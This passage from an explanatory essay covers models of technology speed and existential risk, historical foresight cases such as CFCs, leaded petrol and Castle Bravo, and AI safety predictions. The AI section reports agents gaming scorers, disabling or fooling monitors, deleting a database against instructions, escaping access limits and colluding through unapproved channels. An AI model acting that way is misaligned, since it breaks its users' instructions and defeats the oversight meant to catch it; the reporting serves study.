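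The model includes no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up for safety's sake means blindly hoping that the trend will reverse. They offered a reason for that hope in a second model.

### Why richer people might buy more safety

In the second model, technology sets the maximum a society can consume. A planner chooses what share of that maximum to consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics. In the paper's worked example, the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by the square of the share consumed.

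If technology doubles and people still consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep their consumption where it was, they consume only half of what they could, and the hazard rate falls by half (2 × (1/2)² = 1/2). Technological progress therefore lets a society reduce its risk without consuming less than before.

Whether people take that option depends on how rich they are. A poor society has urgent uses for everything it makes, so it accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. A richer one gains less from further consumption and has a better future to lose, so it gives up a growing share of what it could consume for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. The authors called this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

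In the model, the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to survive indefinitely only if γ (gamma), economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. If γ is 1 or lower, people keep judging that more consumption is worth the danger, and disaster eventually comes.

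The worked example uses a γ of 1.5 and technology that grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. In this example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.011 and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

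Skipping one decade avoids little of the total risk in this example because most of the danger comes later. By the paper's formula, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

### When speed adds danger of its own

So far, we have counted only state hazards. The result changes when the steps themselves are dangerous. Suppose crossing the same stretch at normal speed also brings a step hazard of 1 percent a year, which adds up to 0.5 over 50 years.

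If this hazard is proportional to speed, doubling the speed makes it 2 percent a year for 25 years, so the total is still 0.5. If it grows with the square of speed, it becomes 4 percent a year for 25 years, and the total doubles to 1. The hazard might grow this way if the same few experts had to supervise twice as many experiments at once. The table adds the state hazard to a step hazard that grows with the square of speed.

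| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard (grows with square of speed) | Total | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 89% |
| Normal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Double | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Four times | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 89% |

The total risk is lowest at about 1.4 times the normal speed. Going slower than that leaves the world in danger for too long, and going faster adds more risk than it avoids. If the step hazard were proportional to speed, going faster would always be safer here, because speed would change only the total risk from the state hazard.

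A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage explaining that the safest rate is finite if step hazards rise more than proportionally with speed, but positive as long as any state hazard exists. 2PM itself concludes that slowing down usually makes disaster more likely, but that does not follow for a society already moving faster than the safest rate.

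Trammell and Aschenbrenner also found that good policy can make speed safer, because a planner who sees faster progress takes more precautions. But their formula assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can catch a leak from any laboratory, for example, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They warned that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared precautions.

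### Who chooses the safety policy?

The second model also depends on a planner who weighs safety against consumption sensibly. The planner need not care much about the distant future but must at least respond to danger, which real competitors may not do. In Gan's race model, for example, each developer counts only a third of the protection its own restraint provides.

One reader similarly objected in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries may keep paying for dangerous weapons, however rich they become, because they fear conquest. Greater wealth would then pay for more of these weapons as well as more safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems might acquire fixed goals before people recognise the danger, in which case any extra spending on safety could come too late.

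*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 version for assuming that consumption causes the danger, when new technology seems the more likely cause. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and its authors think this answers him. This change does not settle whether governments would respond as the planner does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accepted that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

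A reader in another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought that stopping might be better if the danger ahead is much greater than today's. Whether it is better depends on how far ahead one looks. If today's hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year and reaching safety carries a cumulative hazard of 1, stopping has a lower total risk for the first 10,000 years and a higher one after that.

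### What safety learning changes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave their own example in which faster progress makes survival impossible. Suppose the hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years. The denominator represents protection, which improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls so slowly that the cumulative hazard has no limit, and disaster is certain.

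The same effect can make it worthwhile to delay a single dangerous step. Suppose a new technology would end a state hazard of 0.02 a year, but introducing it today would bring a one-time step hazard of 1. Safety researchers can halve that step hazard every five years. Waiting ten years lowers the step hazard to 0.25 and adds 0.2 of state hazard, for a total of 0.45, compared with 1 if the technology is introduced today.

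| Years of waiting | Chance of disaster with safety learning | Chance of disaster without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 10 | 36% | 70% |
| 15 | 35% | 73% |
| 20 | 37% | 75% |
| 30 | 46% | 80% |

Without safety learning, waiting doesn't make the step any safer, and each year adds state hazard. With learning, waiting helps as long as another year of research removes more step hazard than the year adds in state hazard. The first year removes about 0.13 and adds 0.02. After about 14 years the two amounts are equal, and further delay makes disaster more likely.

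The crucial assumption is therefore about how much protection people gain from a year of waiting. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models, protection comes only from wealth and more advanced technology, so a slowdown delays it along with everything else. But a slowdown can lower the total risk if people can build protection while the dangerous technology is delayed.

Nobody has measured whether going faster would lower the total risk from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a rule that would keep the danger from a frontier developer below about 1 percent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. In the paper's main scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, so the rule allows 30. By the end, safety research must have cut the hazard rate to 1/57 of its unprotected level. This takes at least 17 months, even if the developer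 puts all its computing power into safety. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, it takes at least 34 months, which is longer than the 30 allowed, so the developer cannot meet both limits.

### Lives lost while cures wait

Delay could also harm people alive now. About 62 million people die each year, and AI far more capable than humans might find cures for many of the causes, including ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing such AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

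Bostrom assumed that people have 40 years left to live on average. With successful superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when x is below about 97 percent.

This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If medicine gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If people valued each later year 3 percent less than the one before, the break-even risk would be about 44 percent, even with the full 1,400 years.

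The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, but people could instead wait and make the technology safer. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years means roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Suppose safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is now 50 percent, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent. That is a relative gain of 10 percent, which easily outweighs a 2.5 percent chance of dying first. After almost nine years, the risk would fall to 20 percent, and waiting another year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. That relative gain is 2.5 percent, the same as the chance of dying, so there would no longer be a reason to wait.

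In most of the cases Bostrom examined, the best delay was also less than ten years. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because a long wait is unnecessary in the first case and useless in the second. Unless the risk is extremely high, the best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still worth having.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists but before its makers deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years. The pause should depend on the results of safety tests, and he warned that a badly run one could do more harm than good. His model assumes that researchers can study the finished system without letting it escape, and the danger would begin before the pause if they could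 not.

Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and left future generations for later work. That choice matters because, if humanity could otherwise last a million years, a year's delay loses only a millionth of its future, and even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would outweigh that loss. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future people count equally and the delay makes extinction less likely.

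A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though it sets aside most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view, not his overall view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

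### How much danger can growth justify?

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. He published the final version of his analysis as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), but the calculation below comes from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

Suppose AI raises living standards by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep the gains. Estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid danger imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent they gain from growth, so they should continue.

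As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. They should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent risk then equals the gain from growth. How soon they reach that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
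|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, it costs 12 percent of consumption from the start, and people should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones (2025) described a similar choice as a single gamble and again found that people would accept a 33 percent risk when γ is 1 but only about 2 percent when they are more averse to risk.

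If γ is 2 or more, higher consumption therefore justifies very little danger, and even unlimited wealth would justify little more. Jones found that much larger risks can become acceptable if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. In both his work and Bostrom's, the strongest case for accepting danger comes from medicine rather than growth.

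Jones said he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the choice. His simple model also leaves out learning about safety, so waiting has no benefit in it. Tom Houlden added the possibility of a useful pause in a forum post, 'The AI Dilemma'. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that some pauses were worthwhile.

### Dangers the technology might end

Advanced AI might also protect people from other disasters, such as engineered pandemics. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argued that delaying AI tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise it if that danger is relatively low.

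If other existential risks add up to 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a ten-year delay adds a cumulative hazard of 0.01. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard from AI by more than that. If the other risks add up to 1 percent a year, the delay must lower the hazard from AI by more than 0.1.

Natural disasters are almost no reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cited an estimate that the chance of a natural disaster ending humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so even a century's delay would add less than a 0.012 percent chance of extinction. The dangers that could justify going faster come mainly from other human technologies.

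Some of those technologies would keep advancing while AI was delayed, and the essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns that halting technology does not keep society as it is. But the argument for going faster also assumes that AI would reduce these dangers. Bostrom thinks AI that falls just short of human abilities could increase them before reducing them, for example by helping more people make biological weapons.

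### A sudden jump after a pause

Critics of pauses also worry about a buildup of unused computing power, which they call a hardware overhang. If companies keep producing chips while AI development stops, developers will have far more computing power when they resume, and their models may then improve very quickly.

Gan's scenario shows how much faster research could go after a pause. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a one-year pause developers have four times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so they resume at twice the original speed. By his equations, if they return to their old habits, the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 11, so the 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

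Developers would then pass each level of capability about 1.4 to 2 times as fast as they would have without the pause. If step hazards are proportional to speed, the total step hazard stays the same. If they grow with the square of speed, the total could as much as double, and safety research during the pause would have to halve the hazard to be sure of offsetting the increase.

A speed limit after the pause could prevent the jump. A developer with four times as much computing power can follow the original 18-month path by using an eighth of that power for capability research, instead of half, and the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to keep both promises. But customers would get nothing for the first two years, and few companies could afford that. The overhang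 might also be smaller than in his scenario, because developers who cannot train new models have less reason to buy chips.

### Speeding up protection

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to faster progress in every technology at once. They agreed that supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that helps people engineer dangerous germs could reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. They also favoured regulating dangerous technologies, since the planner in their model makes the future safer by regulating them.

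McAleese, who was more sympathetic to delay, also wanted to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that moving effort towards safety is different from trying to slow science down.

Both sides can support faster safety work because it reduces the danger and the delay. In the earlier example of a delayed step, if researchers halve the step hazard every five years, the best wait is about 14 years and leaves a 35 percent chance of disaster. If they halve it every two and a half years, the best wait falls to between nine and ten years and the chance of disaster falls to 23 percent.

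It is harder to agree on which work is protective. Better methods for making AI systems follow instructions may prevent accidents, but they also make the systems more useful and profitable, which could bring the next dangerous step sooner.

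## How far can the worst dangers be foreseen?

Protective technology is only useful if people know roughly what they need protection from. Experts have missed some dangers completely and identified others decades before anyone acted. When they have calculated a danger, they have sometimes been right and sometimes badly wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change or stop it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

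The first half of the dilemma is a lack of information. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become clear only as people build it, spread it and fit it into their lives. The second half is a lack of power, which Collingridge attributed largely to "entrenchment". A town that grew up around the car, with shops and jobs miles from people's homes, cannot easily give up cars even if everyone agrees that the fumes are harmful.

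Collingridge thought competition between companies or countries made mistakes harder to correct, because rivals try to get ahead with the same approach and stop looking for alternatives. He put little faith in prediction and preferred technologies in which people can discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, such as systems made of many small units. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

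Some critics object that Collingridge's dilemma treats technology as something that develops by itself and then affects society. In practice, engineers, customers and officials influence each other throughout development, so they have many chances to intervene after they have learned more about the technology and before it becomes hard to change. Collingridge replied that the story of a technology obviously includes its social side. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

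Both halves of the dilemma also have exceptions. People knew enough about the dangers of lead to act before leaded petrol became common, and governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons after whole industries had come to depend on them.

### A harm nobody foresaw

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed whole families. In 1928, the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a safer gas among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. It was neither poisonous nor flammable and reacted with almost nothing. Midgley demonstrated it in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

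CFCs were safe indoors because they are stable, but that stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they eventually drift up that far. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that ultraviolet light would split CFCs at that height and release chlorine. A chlorine atom isn't used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy perhaps 100,000 of them. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

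More careful testing in 1930 would probably not have revealed that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Chemists tested whether a new gas was poisonous or explosive, and the first theory of how ozone forms in the stratosphere appeared only that year. Even in 1973, the British scientist James Lovelock, who had been the first to measure CFCs in the open air, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

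The 1974 warning was also incomplete. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the theory and other uses kept growing. In 1985, British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this loss, because the models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form there in winter. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to a full ban, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover in the 2060s.

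The treaty came 57 years after Midgley's demonstration and 13 years after the first warning. That was soon enough, partly by luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine is about 100 times as destructive to ozone. He thought a catastrophic ozone hole might then have appeared all over the world in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared to explain it.

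### A harm foreseen and ignored

Midgley had also developed leaded petrol, and in that case the warnings came before most of the harm. Needleman and Gee tell the story in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons from early warnings* report (2013). The two reports examine whether people could have acted sooner against known hazards.

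In the early 1920s, General Motors was selling fewer cars than Ford and wanted to offer more powerful engines. Petrol ignited too early in these engines, which caused a damaging "knock". Midgley found that the compound tetraethyl lead prevented it. Alcohol worked too, and in 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting on fuel that was 30 percent alcohol, but lead looked much more profitable.

Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

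In October 1924, five workers at one plant died of lead poisoning within about a week, and 35 others had severe symptoms. The Surgeon General called a conference the following May. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said people might control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country. Industry representatives answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public.

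The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. They studied 252 people for seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might cause disease and asked the government to continue the research. The government never did, and industry funded all the studies for the next 40 years.

The leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. His critics pointed out that both groups had breathed the fumes. At the peak, American vehicles released at least 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Rich countries began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

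Needleman's own research on children helped to end the use of leaded petrol, so he was not a neutral historian. But a private letter by Emery Hayhurst, a health official and paid consultant to the manufacturer, supports his account. Hayhurst told the conference that leaded petrol was safe. A week earlier, he had written that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using it. He set that concern aside because he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations".

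### A fear that calculation ruled out

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton. Nautilus quotes Hans Bethe as saying that he "didn’t believe it from the first minute". When Bethe checked Teller's work, he found unjustified assumptions in it.

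Fusion in heated air can spread only if it releases more energy than the air radiates away. Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. According to Physics Today, he could not call ignition impossible because nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would fuse. Before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly invited bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. In an interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Compton had not seen the calculations and was still uneasy after the war.

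Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, the year after the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the air would always lose more energy than it gained, however hot it became. At the temperature where the safety margin was smallest, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, but no bomb then under consideration could get the air that hot. They had also deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen would fuse. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report remained secret until 1973, so outsiders could not check it.

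The conclusion has held up. In 1961, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb more than 2,000 times as powerful as the first one, and the air did not ignite. The physicists succeeded because they had a precise question and a well-tested theory, and could make cautious assumptions about what they had not measured.

### A calculation that failed

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess for its yield was 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

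The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lighter one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the heavier one, lithium-7, to contribute very little, but fast neutrons split it too, producing much more tritium than they had planned for. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that it is still secret exactly how the scientists made their mistake. Radioactive fallout reached several inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

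*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, complicates this account. It reports that the designers had sent the test's commanders an upper limit of 15 megatons on 18 February. The designers did not expect so large a yield but said that safety plans should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already kept aircraft far enough away to allow for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

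Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would still have been enormous. They worked for the laboratory and the defence agency concerned, so their account may be too favourable, but they cite the message itself. If they are right, allowing for a much larger explosion protected the aircrews from the blast but did not protect the islanders from fallout, because the fallout forecast was also wrong.

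The bomb's yield was two and a half times the best estimate. An error of that size in the energy gained from fusion would have eliminated the smallest safety margin in the ignition report, but that margin applied only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach.

### When the argument is weaker than the estimate

Castle Bravo is one of the examples used by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, to show why people should distrust very small estimates of risk. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only if its argument is sound. The true chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

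P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possible flaw.

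The next table keeps the same assumptions about flaws and changes only the stated risk.

| Stated risk | Total risk | Share of total from a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |

Lowering the stated risk below about one in a million makes little difference to the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10^40. On the assumptions above, the total risk would still be one in a million.

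Ord and colleagues thought it optimistic to assume that only one in a thousand arguments is flawed. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth because the theory of the time didn't include heating by radioactivity. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the theory was sound but the model left out an important reaction. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

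The safety case for an earlier American collider shows how small chances of error add up. Physicists had calculated that the collider's chance of producing "strange matter", which might convert the whole Earth into more strange matter, was below two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, so the original conclusion still held despite the flaw.

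Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If a second argument also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. This works only if the arguments can't fail for the same reason. The safety study for the Geneva collider gave three arguments: small black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would stay electrically charged, and even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars.

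Some readers objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that no known mechanism connects dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause one. They accepted that their own argument might be flawed, but even if there were a 90 percent chance that people should take such reports at face value, the estimate in the example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

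The least certain number in the example is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would stay at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody knows what value to use. Their method therefore gives a good reason not to rely on a tiny estimate, but it does not show what the true risk is.

The method also matters much less for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If the stated risk is 5 or 10 percent, a flaw in the argument could mean the true figure is higher or lower.

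### What researchers predicted about AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named five problems that might cause accidents with AI and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The paper is a useful test of foresight because it is specific and ten years old, and because Dario Amodei now runs a frontier AI developer. The table pairs each problem with an event from 2025 or 2026.

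| Problem | The cleaning robot | Related events in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is faster than going round it | A coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | Covers up dirt so that it sees none | Agents interfered with the programs that scored them |
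| Supervision that is too costly to do often | Cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away | Monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but agents could sometimes fool or disable them |
| Unsafe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | An agent in training got round the limits on its internet access |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Uses methods from a factory in an office | A chatbot's safety training worked less well in very long conversations |

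The clearest successful prediction was reward hacking. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work. A year later, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

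Such matches are easier to find than they look, because the five problems are broad. Almost any accident could be described as a system changing things it should have left alone or failing in new conditions. Researchers had also already seen small versions of several of these problems in simple programs. They correctly expected known faults to persist as systems improved, which is easier than foreseeing a new kind of fault. They did not say when the faults would appear or how serious they would be.

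Identifying the problems did not prevent them. Ten years after Amodei and his colleagues proposed research on avoiding such accidents, his company disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations during tests.

The most surprising behaviour of 2026 was only partly on the list. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on a security test in separate environments. They were not supposed to communicate, but they began exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. This included the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

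The cheating was reward hacking, but nothing in the 2016 list covers hundreds of agents organising themselves. Lewis Hammond and colleagues had already named collusion, in February 2025, as one of three main ways groups of AI agents might fail. The evidence about what happened is limited. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied mostly one week of activity, according to the summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

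The 2016 list also left out a harm that came from ordinary conversation. In 2025, doctors and journalists described people whose delusions had apparently grown stronger during long exchanges with chatbots. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written in 1976 that even brief use of his very simple chatbot could induce delusional thinking in normal people.

Some fears have not come true so far. METR knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it to produce false news and spam. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

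### Missed, or named and not believed?

One reading of this record is that experts usually miss the gravest dangers. The best evidence is CFCs, which were dangerous because of a process that nobody understood when they were introduced. The Antarctic ozone hole also supports this reading, because it surprised even the scientists who already expected damage. On this reading, the worst danger from AI may be one that nobody has foreseen.

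On the other reading, a few people often recognize the danger early but fail to persuade others. Leaded petrol fits this reading well, as do Hammond's warning about collusion and Weizenbaum's about chatbots. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a similar case, the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned against launching it in cold weather in January 1986, managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

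Whether a danger counts as foreseen depends partly on how precise the warning has to be. In 1974, Molina and Rowland correctly predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but not where the worst damage would occur or how quickly. Someone foresaw almost every danger if a broad warning is enough, but hardly any if the warning must include the mechanism, place and scale.

Hindsight also makes the second reading look stronger than it is. After a disaster, historians search the archives for people who predicted it and usually find some, but they rarely search for people who confidently predicted disasters that never happened. People's memories of their own predictions are biased too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, when students believed an event had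 happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

Many predicted disasters do not happen. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines on that scale did not occur. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease. The accidents that biologists feared before they met at Asilomar have not happened either, although their precautions may have helped prevent them.

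In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four, including the swine flu programme. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. But they counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it. Many failed predictions never led to any action, so their result is weak evidence of how often warnings in general are right.

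If only one warning in a hundred is right, someone who ignores a particular warning will usually be right to do so. The officials of 1926 had less excuse, because they had better evidence than a prediction. They knew that lead was a poison and that workers had died, and their own committee had asked for a longer study.

Both readings are partly right, for different kinds of danger. People foresee harm best when a new product resembles something they already know to be harmful, as leaded petrol did, or when a fault has already appeared on a small scale, as reward hacking had. They do much worse when the harm depends on an unknown process or on how a large number of separate parts interact. Calculation can settle some of these questions, but only if somebody thinks to ask them and has a reliable theory. Physicists in the 1940s had a theory that let them compare the energy heated air would gain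 with the energy it would lose, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system more capable than its makers would behave.

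## Is delay useful when the danger is unknown?

When nobody knows what a new technology's worst danger is, a delay helps only if people use the time to discover the danger, make it less likely or prepare to survive it.

### The precautionary principle

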